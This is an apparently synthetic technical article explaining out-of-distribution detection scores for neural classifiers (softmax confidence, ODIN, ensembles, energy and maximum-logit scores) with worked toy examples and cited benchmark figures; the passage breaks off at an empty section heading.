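# Out-of-distribution scores that depend on a classification head

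## What an out-of-distribution score is and what a classification head supplies

An out-of-distribution score is a number indicating how closely an input resembles the data a machine-learning model was trained on. The model's operator compares the score with a threshold. Inputs that score above it are processed as normal, and those below it go to, for instance, a human reviewer or a safe fallback. Research on these scores developed around classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of categories, and most of the well-known scores use something that only a classifier has.

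A score is needed because a trained model returns an answer for every input of the right format. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and names a dish because it has no category for selfies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a diagnostic system that misjudges a disease absent from its training data. The answer itself often gives no warning, since a classifier can attach high confidence to an answer that is badly wrong. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) calls this failing silently.

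Most commonly used scores are post-hoc, meaning one computes them from a finished model without retraining it. Yang and colleagues note that this matters in production, where the cost of retraining can be prohibitive.

### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and the kinds of shift

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work, so they wrote one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing scores. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if, for any share below 100%, some region holds more than that share of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. The definition applies to pairs of input and label, and the label need not be a class. For example, if a model predicts how positive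 a film review is, a sentence about something unrelated to films is OOD. The definition is strict enough to exclude some cases that many people would call OOD, such as scans from a second hospital that differ systematically from the training hospital's scans but still overlap with them a good deal.

New inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Semantic shift means that inputs belong to categories absent from the training set, as when a recognition system trained without bicycles is shown one. Covariate shift means that the categories are the same but their members look different, as when night changes the appearance of objects the system was trained on. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent axes, so an input can show either or both.

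Research on OOD detection has mostly concerned semantic shift. If only semantic shift counts, a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, as Zhang and colleagues insist, and flagging it is a mistake. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, since the designers of a medical classifier may want it to refuse any image that deviates from its training data, and a game-playing agent may be unable to cope with a changed environment. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends partly on what users expect the model to handle.

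The usual meaning of "semantic shift" also depends on a list of categories. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) applies the term to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take and there is no such list. There it means a change in how the environment behaves, such as a different coefficient of friction on a car's tyres.

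Researchers divide OOD inputs into near and far. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD datasets differ from the training data only in their categories, while far-OOD datasets also have an obvious change of style or domain. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories, photographs of other objects are near and images of handwritten digits are far. This division works less well for ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 categories are so diverse that almost anything resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped its OOD datasets by how hard they were to detect with existing scores, so "near" on that benchmark means difficult to detect rather than similar in content.

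### Threshold, AUROC and FPR95

A detector accepts input x if its score S(x) is at least the threshold γ, and flags it otherwise. Under the convention in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a higher score means more in-distribution. Quantities that are lower for familiar inputs, such as distances, take a minus sign to fit this convention. γ is commonly set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so choosing it requires only in-distribution data.

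Evaluating a score requires OOD inputs, and the two most common metrics are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

A small example shows how to calculate FPR95 and AUROC. Suppose one of 20 ID inputs scores 1 and the other 19 score the integers from 5 to 23, while five OOD inputs score 0, 2, 3, 4 and 10.5. A threshold of 5 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs, or 95%. It also accepts one of the five OOD inputs, the one at 10.5, so FPR95 is 20%. For AUROC, we compare every ID input with every OOD input, which gives 100 pairs. All 20 ID inputs score above 0, 19 score above each of 2, 3 and 4, and 13 score above 10.5. The ID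 input therefore scores higher in 20 + 57 + 13 = 90 of the 100 pairs, and AUROC is 0.90. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged.

Published figures need care because the signs and names vary. The software library described in pytorch-ood's *Detectors* gives larger scores to outliers, as do Zhang and colleagues. Flipping the sign doesn't change AUROC if one also swaps which group counts as positive, but FPR95 can change even then. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, catching at least 95% of five OOD inputs means catching all five, so the threshold must be above 10.5. Seven of the 20 ID inputs then fall below it, which gives an FPR95 of 35%, compared with 20% under the other definition.

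Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are, though their frequency matters a great deal in deployment. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs flags about 50 of the other 999, so even a score with an FPR95 of zero produces about 50 false alarms for each OOD input it detects. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which changes with the proportion of positives.

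### The parts of a classifier

A neural classifier has two parts. The encoder, which is every layer before the last, turns an input x into a list of numbers h(x), the features. The classification head, usually a single linear layer, turns the features into one number per class. In the notation of *ReAct* (2021), the head consists of a weight matrix W, with one row per class, and a bias vector b. Its outputs are the logits:

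z = W h(x) + b

The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The class with the largest logit has the largest probability, and it becomes the prediction.

A toy classifier has two features, three classes and no bias. The rows of its weight matrix W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Each logit is the dot product of one row with the feature vector.

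| Input | Status | Features | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ID | (4, 0) | (4, 0, −4) |
| b | OOD | (1, 1) | (1, 1, −2) |

Input a's first logit is 4 higher than its next highest, while input b produces a tie between the first two classes. The feature vector has length 4 for a and about 1.4 for b.

The ID and OOD labels of the two inputs are assumptions that can't be derived from their features. An ID photograph showing objects from two classes might also have features (1, 1). An OOD input might have features (4, 0), and any score that depends only on the features would then give it the same value as a. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* with a classifier trained on cats and dogs. The classifier may confidently label an airplane as one of the two animals if the image happens to contain the features that distinguish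 them.

Information can disappear at each step from features to probabilities. Moving the features in a direction at right angles to every row of W changes no logit. An encoder with 512 features and a head with ten classes has at least 502 independent directions of this kind. *CORE* (2026) calls this a blind spot of logit-based scores, because an OOD input with confident logits looks normal however unusual the rest of its features are. The toy head, unlike a real network, has no such direction because its rows span the plane. The softmax then removes the overall level of the logits, since only the differences between them affect the probabilities. For example, logits of (4, 0, −4) and (14, 10, 6) give identical probabilities.

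The best-known scores use different quantities from the classifier: probabilities, logits or features. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class. The energy score is the log of the summed exponentials of the logits. The Mahalanobis score measures how far the features lie from the nearest class mean, accounting for the data's spread and correlations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *ViM* that relying on only one of these quantities is fragile, because some OOD inputs are easy to detect from the features but not the logits, and others from the logits but not the features, and their score combines the two.

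The starting point also affects what a user needs. Pytorch-ood lists more than thirty detectors. Most of those that take logits work on the model as is, while most of those that take features must first be fitted on ID data. A user who has downloaded a model without its training set can compute MSP immediately but has no class means to measure distances from.

### Four things a score may borrow from classification

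*SABRE* (2026) follows the usual division of post-hoc scores into those that use the classifier's response and those that use the geometry of the feature space "rather than the head". This division describes the formulas fairly, but it is too coarse to predict what happens when the classifier is removed, because a score can ignore the head and still rely on classification in other ways. A score may depend on four things that classification supplies.

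1. Several competing outputs. A softmax probability is a comparison, and the predicted class can only have a high one if the other classes have low ones. With a single output there is nothing to compare, and the softmax returns 1 for every input.

2. The head's weights. Every score computed from logits uses W indirectly. Some use it in other ways as well. DICE, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues catalogue, sets part of the last layer's weights to zero before computing the logits. The residual score, one half of ViM, is a less obvious case. It measures how far the features stray from the main directions of the training features, with no logit or class label in the formula. Yet the measurement starts from the origin o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) sets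 out. A model without a head has no such point, and one would have to choose another origin.

3. Class labels for the training data. The Mahalanobis score needs a mean for each class, so someone has to know which training inputs belong together. Another catalogued method, SHE, stores a template representation for each class and compares new inputs with it.

4. Features shaped by training on classes. An encoder trained to tell classes apart has a reason to keep what separates them and no reason to keep the rest. Li and colleagues make the point with a network that learns only to separate trucks from cars, which need not learn whatever would set a dog apart from both. A score that measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest stored training features uses no logits, head weights or labels, but it still inherits this selection.

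The table shows how five scores use the first three. In their standard form, all five also take their features from an encoder trained on classes.

| Score | Competing outputs | Head's weights | Class labels when fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Yes | Through the logits | No |
| Energy | Yes | Through the logits | No |
| Mahalanobis | No | No | Yes |
| Nearest training features | No | No | No |
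| ViM | Yes | Through the logits, and to set the origin | No |

Losing one of the four does not always cause a visible failure. If the model has only one output, MSP is constant, which is easy to see in a plot. But if the encoder learned from something other than classes, a nearest-neighbour distance still looks ordinary for each input, and only a test on known OOD inputs can show whether it still separates them from ID inputs.

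## Scores from softmax uncertainty

The oldest OOD scores for neural classifiers are based on how uncertain the classifier is about the label. The score is high when the softmax puts nearly all its probability on one class and low when it spreads the probability over several. This approach relies on unfamiliar inputs producing uncertain predictions more often than familiar ones do, which is often true, although ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

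### Maximum softmax probability and entropy

With K classes, the formula for MSP is

MSP(x) = max_k p_k

It ranges from 1/K, when all classes are equally likely, to 1. Entropy takes every class probability into account:

H(x) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

The entropy H(x) is in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes have equal probability. High entropy means uncertainty, so the OOD score is −H(x).

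The toy classifier from the previous section gives these values:

| Input | Probabilities | MSP | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (ID) | (0.982, 0.018, 0.0003) | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| b (OOD) | (0.488, 0.488, 0.024) | 0.49 | 0.79 |

Both scores rank a above b. The entropy of b is below the three-class maximum of log 3, or about 1.10 nats, because its third class has almost no probability. But MSP and entropy don't always give the same ranking. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have an MSP of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04 nats.

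Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP in 2016 as a baseline for later methods. They wanted a single score that could detect both misclassified and OOD inputs, and they tested it on images, text and speech. For the OOD tests on images, they trained a classifier on one dataset, used its test set as the ID inputs, and took the OOD inputs from other datasets or random noise. With photographs of scenes as the OOD inputs, AUROC was 0.95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.91 for a CIFAR-100 classifier. A classifier trained on MNIST's handwritten digits reached 0.91 against a mixture of other characters, greyscale photographs and noise.

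Detection was weaker when the OOD inputs resembled the training data. A topic classifier trained on 15 newsgroups reached 0.75 against posts from five other newsgroups. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text reached 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on weblogs, which are closer to newspaper style.

The same experiments showed that MSP isn't a reliable estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. The digit classifier gave Gaussian noise an average MSP of 0.91. MSP still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because the digits usually scored even higher. A threshold therefore has to be based on the scores of ID inputs. A cutoff of 0.9 would have accepted much of the noise.

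Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the softmax probabilities from the uniform distribution, and its results were close to those of MSP. This divergence equals log K − H(x), so it ranks inputs exactly as negative entropy does.

### ODIN

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which keeps MSP as the final score but alters the logits and the input before computing it. ODIN works on an already trained network and has four steps.

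1. Run the network on x and note the predicted class ŷ.
2. Divide the logits by a temperature T before the softmax: S_k(x; T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).
3. Compute the gradient of log S_ŷ(x; T) with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the probability of ŷ: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S_ŷ(x; T)).
4. Run the network on x̃ and use the largest S_k(x̃; T) as the score.

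The changed image serves only to compute the score. If ODIN accepts the input, the network classifies the original image.

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. With T = 1000 and no change to the input, the toy classifier's MSP is 0.3347 for a and 0.3337 for b. Both are close to one third, but a still ranks higher, and detection depends only on the ranking. Liang and colleagues showed with a Taylor expansion that at high temperatures the score depends almost entirely on the mean gap between the largest logit and the others:

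U₁(x) = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_{k≠ŷ} (z_ŷ − z_k)

This gap is 6 for a and 1.5 for b.

Temperature can also change the ranking. Suppose a third input, c, has features (5, 4) and logits (5, 4, −9). Its ordinary MSP is 0.73, well below a's 0.98, because the second class comes close to the first. But its mean gap is 7.5, so at T = 1000 it ranks above a. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, whose logit for "dog" was close to the one for "cat" and far above those for cars and trucks. In an OOD image with one large logit, the remaining logits were close together. A high temperature therefore helps distinguish ID images that resemble one other class from OOD images like this one. Most of the benefit was reached by T = 100.

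For small ε, the change to the pixels raises the log of the score by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Liang and colleagues observed that ID images tended to have larger gradients than OOD images with the same softmax score, so the same ε raised the ID images' scores more. When ε is too large, the approximation breaks down, and detection got worse.

Liang and colleagues tested a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10 against crops from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They reported that FPR95 fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, it fell from 67.8% to 17.3%. But they chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, and an operator seldom has a sample of the inputs that will turn up. They did report that the choice of OOD images for this tuning hardly mattered.

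ODIN improved on MSP much less when the OOD classes were similar to the training classes. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD inputs. FPR95 was 84.1% with MSP and 81.1% with ODIN.

### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A single network normally gives one set of probabilities per input. *SABRE* describes a deep ensemble as aggregating several independently trained models. Monte Carlo dropout gets several sets of probabilities from one network by leaving dropout on when making predictions. Dropout, which is used during training, sets randomly chosen activations to zero, so each run on the same input uses a slightly different network.

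With M members, whether separate networks or dropout runs, the averaged probabilities are

p̄_k = (1 / M) Σ_m p_k^(m)

One can compute MSP or entropy from p̄ as before. The entropy of p̄, or predictive entropy, is high if the members are undecided and also if each is confident but in a different class. Mutual information isolates the disagreement by subtracting the members' own average entropy:

MI(x) = H(p̄) − (1 / M) Σ_m H(p^(m))

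The mutual information MI(x) is zero when all ensemble members give the same probabilities, and it can't exceed H(p̄), the entropy of their averaged probabilities. A high value suggests an OOD input, so the score is −MI(x).

If two members both give input b's probabilities, (0.488, 0.488, 0.024), the averaged MSP is 0.49, the predictive entropy is 0.79 and the mutual information is 0. If instead one member's logits are (4, 0, −4) and the other's are (0, 4, −4), the averaged MSP is 0.50 and the predictive entropy is 0.70, close to the values for the first pair, but the mutual information is 0.60. A photograph that really could belong to either of two classes should produce the first pattern. Members that learned different rules may produce the second when they apply those rules to something none of them saw in training.

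Mutual information doesn't reliably give a better detector, though. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested both quantities with Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over weights. They drew 500 sets of weights for each test and applied the formulas above. Their members are therefore neither separately trained networks nor dropout runs, but the scores are the same. These are the average AUROCs over four OOD datasets:

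| Training data | Entropy, ordinary network | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.687 |

Better classification could explain part of the gain on MNIST, but it can't explain most of it. The Bayesian network was 95% accurate and the ordinary one 88%, but with 5,000 training images the accuracies were 98% and 97%, and predictive entropy still averaged 0.956 over the four results, against 0.794 for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, averaging predictions added very little and mutual information did badly. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the simpler prior over weights they used there. Disagreement is informative only if the members differ in a useful way, which depends on how one produces them.

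### Why confidence can stay high far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large class of classifiers becomes more certain as inputs move further from the training data. Their theorem covers networks built from linear layers, convolutions, pooling and ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. In the proof, they multiply an input x by a growing number α.

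1. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The boundaries lie where some unit switches between zero and a positive value.
2. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight line. This line can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it, and there are only finitely many regions, so from some α onwards it stays in a single region.
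3. In this last region, the logit for class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩ eventually has the largest logit, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax probability of the leading class is 1 / (1 + the sum of the exponentials of minus its leads). As the leads grow, the sum goes to zero and the probability goes to 1.

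The theorem requires that no two classes have identical v_k in a region, and identical v_k would be very unusual in a trained network. It also excludes inputs for which two classes tie exactly. Input b in the toy classifier is one of these, because multiplying its features (1, 1) by any number leaves the first two logits equal. Changing the features to (1.1, 1) breaks the tie. The MSP is then 0.51, and it rises to 0.73 when the features are multiplied by 10 and to more than 0.9999 when they are multiplied by 100.

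A higher temperature only slows this down, since it divides every lead by the same T. Hein and colleagues add that ODIN can't detect such inputs either, because it first changes the input to raise the confidence further. An ensemble helps only if its members disagree. Far enough out, each ReLU member puts nearly all its probability on one class. If that class is the same for every member, the averaged MSP approaches 1 and the mutual information approaches 0.

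Hein and colleagues tested the prediction by multiplying images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The multiplied images have pixel values outside the valid range, but when they brought the values back into range, at least 98.7% of the images on every dataset still received more than 95% confidence.

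Noise that they had not multiplied was less of a problem. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence was 0.825 on this noise and 0.949 on its own test images, and AUROC was 0.827. When they searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the image with the highest confidence, mean confidence reached 1.000 and AUROC dropped to 0.035, which means MSP ranked the OOD images above the ID ones almost every time.

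Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each logit is a weighted sum of functions that peak at training examples. Far from all the training examples, these functions are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved this as well, but they had no equivalent for ordinary deep networks. There they could reduce the problem but not eliminate it, by retraining networks to give equal probabilities on noise and on nearby inputs where confidence was highest. For CIFAR-10, this cut mean confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100 and raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3. The effect on realistic OOD images varied. AUROC against SVHN's house numbers rose from 0.850 to 0.981, but against CIFAR-100 images, which are more similar to the training data, it barely changed, from 0.856 to 0.852.

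### Why softmax confidence still works moderately well

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that published AUROC values for detecting unfamiliar inputs with softmax confidence range from 0.75 to 0.99, compared with about 0.5 if confidence carried no information about them. They also point out that methods designed specifically to capture uncertainty usually add only 0.01 to 0.05. To explain why softmax confidence works this well, they examined the geometry of the classification head and the features it receives.

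Each logit is a dot product, so without a bias it equals

z_k = ‖w_k‖ · ‖h(x)‖ · cos θ_k

where w_k is the head's weight vector for class k and θ_k is the angle between it and the features. Longer features widen the gaps between logits and so act like a lower temperature. Input a's features have length 4, and shrinking them to b's length of 1.4 without changing their direction lowers its MSP from 0.98 to 0.77.

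Pearce and colleagues first examined how training arranges the weight vectors. In theory, the training loss for K classes is lowest when the vectors have equal length and are spread evenly in all directions. The angle θ between any two then satisfies cos θ = −1/(K − 1), which gives 120 degrees for three classes. The heads of trained networks came reasonably close to this arrangement, except that the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in somewhat similar directions. An even spread leaves more room near the boundaries between classes, where an OOD input has to land to receive a low score.

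To test whether this arrangement matters, they fixed the head's weights in several patterns, trained the rest of the network on three MNIST digits, and used clothing images from Fashion-MNIST as OOD inputs. Test accuracy was about 99.5% with every pattern, but AUROC was high only for the evenly spread head and for one whose weights could change during training. Classifiers with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in OOD detection because of their heads.

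The encoder mainly keeps information that distinguishes the classes, so an unrelated image usually activates few features, or activates them in unusual combinations. Its feature vector therefore tends to be shorter and less aligned with any one class. When the head's class weight vectors are evenly spread, both the shorter length and the weaker alignment lower the softmax confidence.

Pearce and colleagues tested this by training a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels. They fed it 2²⁷ (about 134 million) random patterns and collected those it classified with the highest confidence in each class. These looked noisy but resembled the digits. This evidence is only suggestive, because it relies on looking at a few examples per class and covers a tiny fraction of the 2⁸¹ possible patterns.

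This is consistent with Hein's theorem because the two groups use "far" differently. Hein and colleagues scale inputs up without limit, while Pearce and colleagues consider unfamiliar images with ordinary pixel values. Pearce and colleagues argue that plots with two input dimensions, where scaling is the obvious way to make an outlier, have made people too pessimistic about softmax confidence. They note that a digit with brighter pixels is arguably still a digit. Their argument doesn't cover someone deliberately searching for high-confidence inputs, and it is weaker for data without natural limits, such as some sensor readings.

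Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much different causes contribute to the failures of softmax confidence. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. Mean AUROC was 0.884 with entropy and 0.926 with a density model, which scores an input by how common its features were in training. They attribute the difference of 0.042 to ambiguous ID images and to OOD inputs whose features lie away from the training features but still get confident softmax outputs. They attribute the remaining 0.074, the gap between the density model and a perfect AUROC of 1, to OOD inputs whose features coincide with those of ID inputs, which no score computed from the last layer could separate. This estimate is probably too high, since it includes any error in the density model.

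Pre-training helped a lot. A network pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned reached 0.990 with MSP and 0.995 with entropy, averaged over five datasets. But the datasets were of satellite images, cancer, pets, flowers and beans, which are easy to tell apart. Pearce and colleagues caution that softmax confidence may be less effective on other kinds of OOD input.

### How MSP compares now

The detection results from 2016 and 2017 are now history. MSP itself remains in use, and *VOLTA* (2026) still describes it as the simplest and most widely used baseline. In a recent comparison on CIFAR-10, it beat ODIN clearly. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and averaged results over six OOD datasets:

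| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.2% | 0.898 |
| ODIN | 63.8% | 0.863 |
| LogitGap | 34.9% | 0.906 |

LogitGap, their own score, is in its full form the mean gap U₁, which dominates ODIN at high temperatures. A refined version uses only the largest few logits. Since a score this close to ODIN's did well, a high temperature alone probably doesn't explain ODIN's weaker results. The change to the pixels and the choice of settings are other possible causes, but the comparison doesn't separate them. ODIN had the higher AUROC against MNIST digits (0.952 to 0.926) but the lower one against CIFAR-100 (0.822 to 0.872).

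On ImageNet, whether ODIN does better than MSP depends on the network. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) reports FPR95 averaged over five OOD datasets. With a DenseNet-121, it was 64.6% for MSP and 51.2% for ODIN, and with a MobileNet-v2 it was 71.3% and 58.7%. With an EfficientNet-b0, MSP was slightly better, at 67.1% compared with 68.2% for ODIN. The paper's own method did better than both on all three networks, with FPR95 between 30% and 47%. Whether the energy score did better than MSP also depended on the network.

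All current scores have high error rates on harder OOD images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares 21 post-hoc scores on eight classifiers, using OOD images found in ImageNet's validation set. At the usual threshold, MSP accepted between 70.5% and 85.8% of these images, and its AUROC was between 0.717 and 0.757. MSP is far from the best choice on this benchmark, but even the lowest FPR95 for any score on any classifier was 64.4%.

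### A distribution over at least two labels

MSP, entropy, ODIN and mutual information are all functions of softmax probabilities, which don't depend on the overall level of the logits. A constant c added to every logit cancels:

exp(z_k + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = e^c exp(z_k) / (e^c Σ_j exp(z_j)) = p_k

MSP and entropy therefore stay the same. In ODIN, dividing by T turns c into c/T, which cancels in the same way, so log S_ŷ and its gradient don't change. In an ensemble, even adding a different constant to each member's logits doesn't change the averaged probabilities or the mutual information.

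Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) discards their overall level, which might be useful. For example, in a classifier with three classes, logits of (4, 0, −4) and (−2, −6, −10) both give an MSP of 0.98, although every logit in the second set is negative. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), on plant diseases, tests a head that keeps this information by replacing the softmax with five separate sigmoid outputs, each trained to predict whether the image belongs to one class. The sigmoid 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a logit of 4 into 0.98 and a logit of −2 into 0.12, so it separates the two cases. Such a head requires different training, and each of its outputs is still a distribution over two labels, "this class" and "not this class".

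All these scores need at least two labels, but not necessarily two output units. A binary classifier with a single sigmoid output z gives the same probabilities as a softmax over the logits (z, 0). With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so for a single network, MSP, entropy and temperature-scaled MSP rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC. The choice between them matters only when there are three or more classes.

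With one label, MSP is always 1, so entropy and mutual information are always 0. ODIN fails too. Its log S_ŷ is always 0, so the gradient is also 0 and gives no direction for perturbing the pixels.

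## Scores from energy and raw logits

Energy and maximum-logit scores use the logits directly, so they keep the overall logit level that softmax normalization removes. They can beat MSP by a wide margin, though they do worse on some networks. Ordinary classifier training doesn't ensure that energy follows the density of the training data, which is the usual explanation for why the energy score works.

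### Energy and its relation to MSP

The energy of an input is minus the log of the softmax's denominator:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the negative energy, −E(x), as an OOD score. The name comes from physics, where states with lower energy are more probable. By analogy, familiar inputs should have low energy and therefore a high score. For K classes, the negative energy is at least the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log K.

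Taking the log of MSP shows how the two scores are related:

log MSP(x) = max_k z_k − log Σ_k exp(z_k) = max_k z_k + E(x)

For the toy classifier, this gives:

| Input | Maximum logit | Negative energy | log MSP | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (ID) | 4 | 4.02 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| b (OOD) | 1 | 1.72 | −0.72 | 0.49 |

Liu and colleagues use this identity to criticize MSP. ID inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit, which raises log MSP, but also a lower energy, which reduces it, so the two differences partly cancel. Their example is two images given to a WideResNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image had an MSP of 1.0 and a house number from SVHN had 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The identity implies that their largest logits were about 11.2 and 7.1, so the maximum logit would have separated this pair just as well as energy did.

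### How much energy improves detection

For the same kind of network, Liu and colleagues reported these results on six OOD datasets:

| OOD dataset | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.0% | 33.7% | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| Places365 | 59.5% | 40.1% | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | 48.5% | 35.6% | 0.919 | 0.910 |
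| LSUN, cropped | 30.8% | 8.3% | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.2% | 27.6% | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Average | 51.0% | 33.0% | 0.909 | 0.919 |

With energy, average FPR95 fell by 18 percentage points, but average AUROC rose by only 0.01, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets. The two results can differ because FPR95 depends on a single threshold and AUROC on the whole ranking. On Textures, fewer OOD images passed the usual threshold with energy, but those that did ranked higher among the ID images. An operator who sets a different threshold might therefore see no benefit.

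The improvement was smaller with CIFAR-100 as the training data, where average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%. With SVHN, it fell from 22.5% to 13.8%.

In the CIFAR-10 comparison from the previous section, Liang and colleagues later found the opposite of Liu and colleagues' FPR95 result. Energy's average FPR95 was 48.3%, compared with 37.2% for MSP, while AUROC was almost the same (0.900 and 0.898). The network and some of the OOD datasets differed from those in the earlier study, and the definition of FPR95 may have differed too, since Liang and colleagues followed OpenOOD's protocol. Still, they compared the two scores under the same conditions.

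The energy score can also include a temperature T, which makes it T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T). As T approaches 0, the score approaches the maximum logit. When T is large, it is close to T log K plus the mean logit, so the largest logit has little more influence than the rest. Liu and colleagues found that FPR95 rose as they increased T from 1 to 1000, and they recommend T = 1, which leaves no parameter to tune.

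### The maximum logit

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed an even simpler score:

MaxLogit(x) = max_k z_k

The maximum logit was proposed as a score for classifiers that have hundreds of classes, many of them similar. If a photograph could show either of two dog breeds, the softmax divides the probability between them, so MSP is low even though the dog is a familiar kind of image. The maximum logit stays high because a second large logit doesn't reduce it. Input c from the previous section, with logits (5, 4, −9), has a lower MSP than input a (0.73 compared with 0.98) but a higher maximum logit (5 compared with 4).

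On CIFAR-10, which has only ten fairly distinct classes, replacing MSP with the maximum logit barely changed average AUROC, from 0.901 to 0.902. For a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, which has 365 scene categories, average AUROC over five OOD datasets rose from 0.760 to 0.858. The gain varied widely between those datasets. It was largest on computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98, but on photographs of scenes in 69 other categories AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. For a network trained on ImageNet-1K, AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.87 on textures and from 0.79 to 0.83 on scenes.

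The maximum logit also works in multi-label classification, where an image can belong to several classes at once and each class has its own sigmoid output. Hendrycks and colleagues trained multi-label classifiers on PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, two datasets of everyday scenes, and used images from 20 other classes as OOD inputs. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.909 on PASCAL VOC and 0.903 on MS-COCO. Applying a softmax to the MS-COCO logits to compute MSP lowered AUROC by almost 0.2. The average logit had an AUROC of only 0.479 on PASCAL VOC and 0.555 on MS-COCO, so most of the useful information was in which logits were high, not in their overall level.

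### Using the other logits

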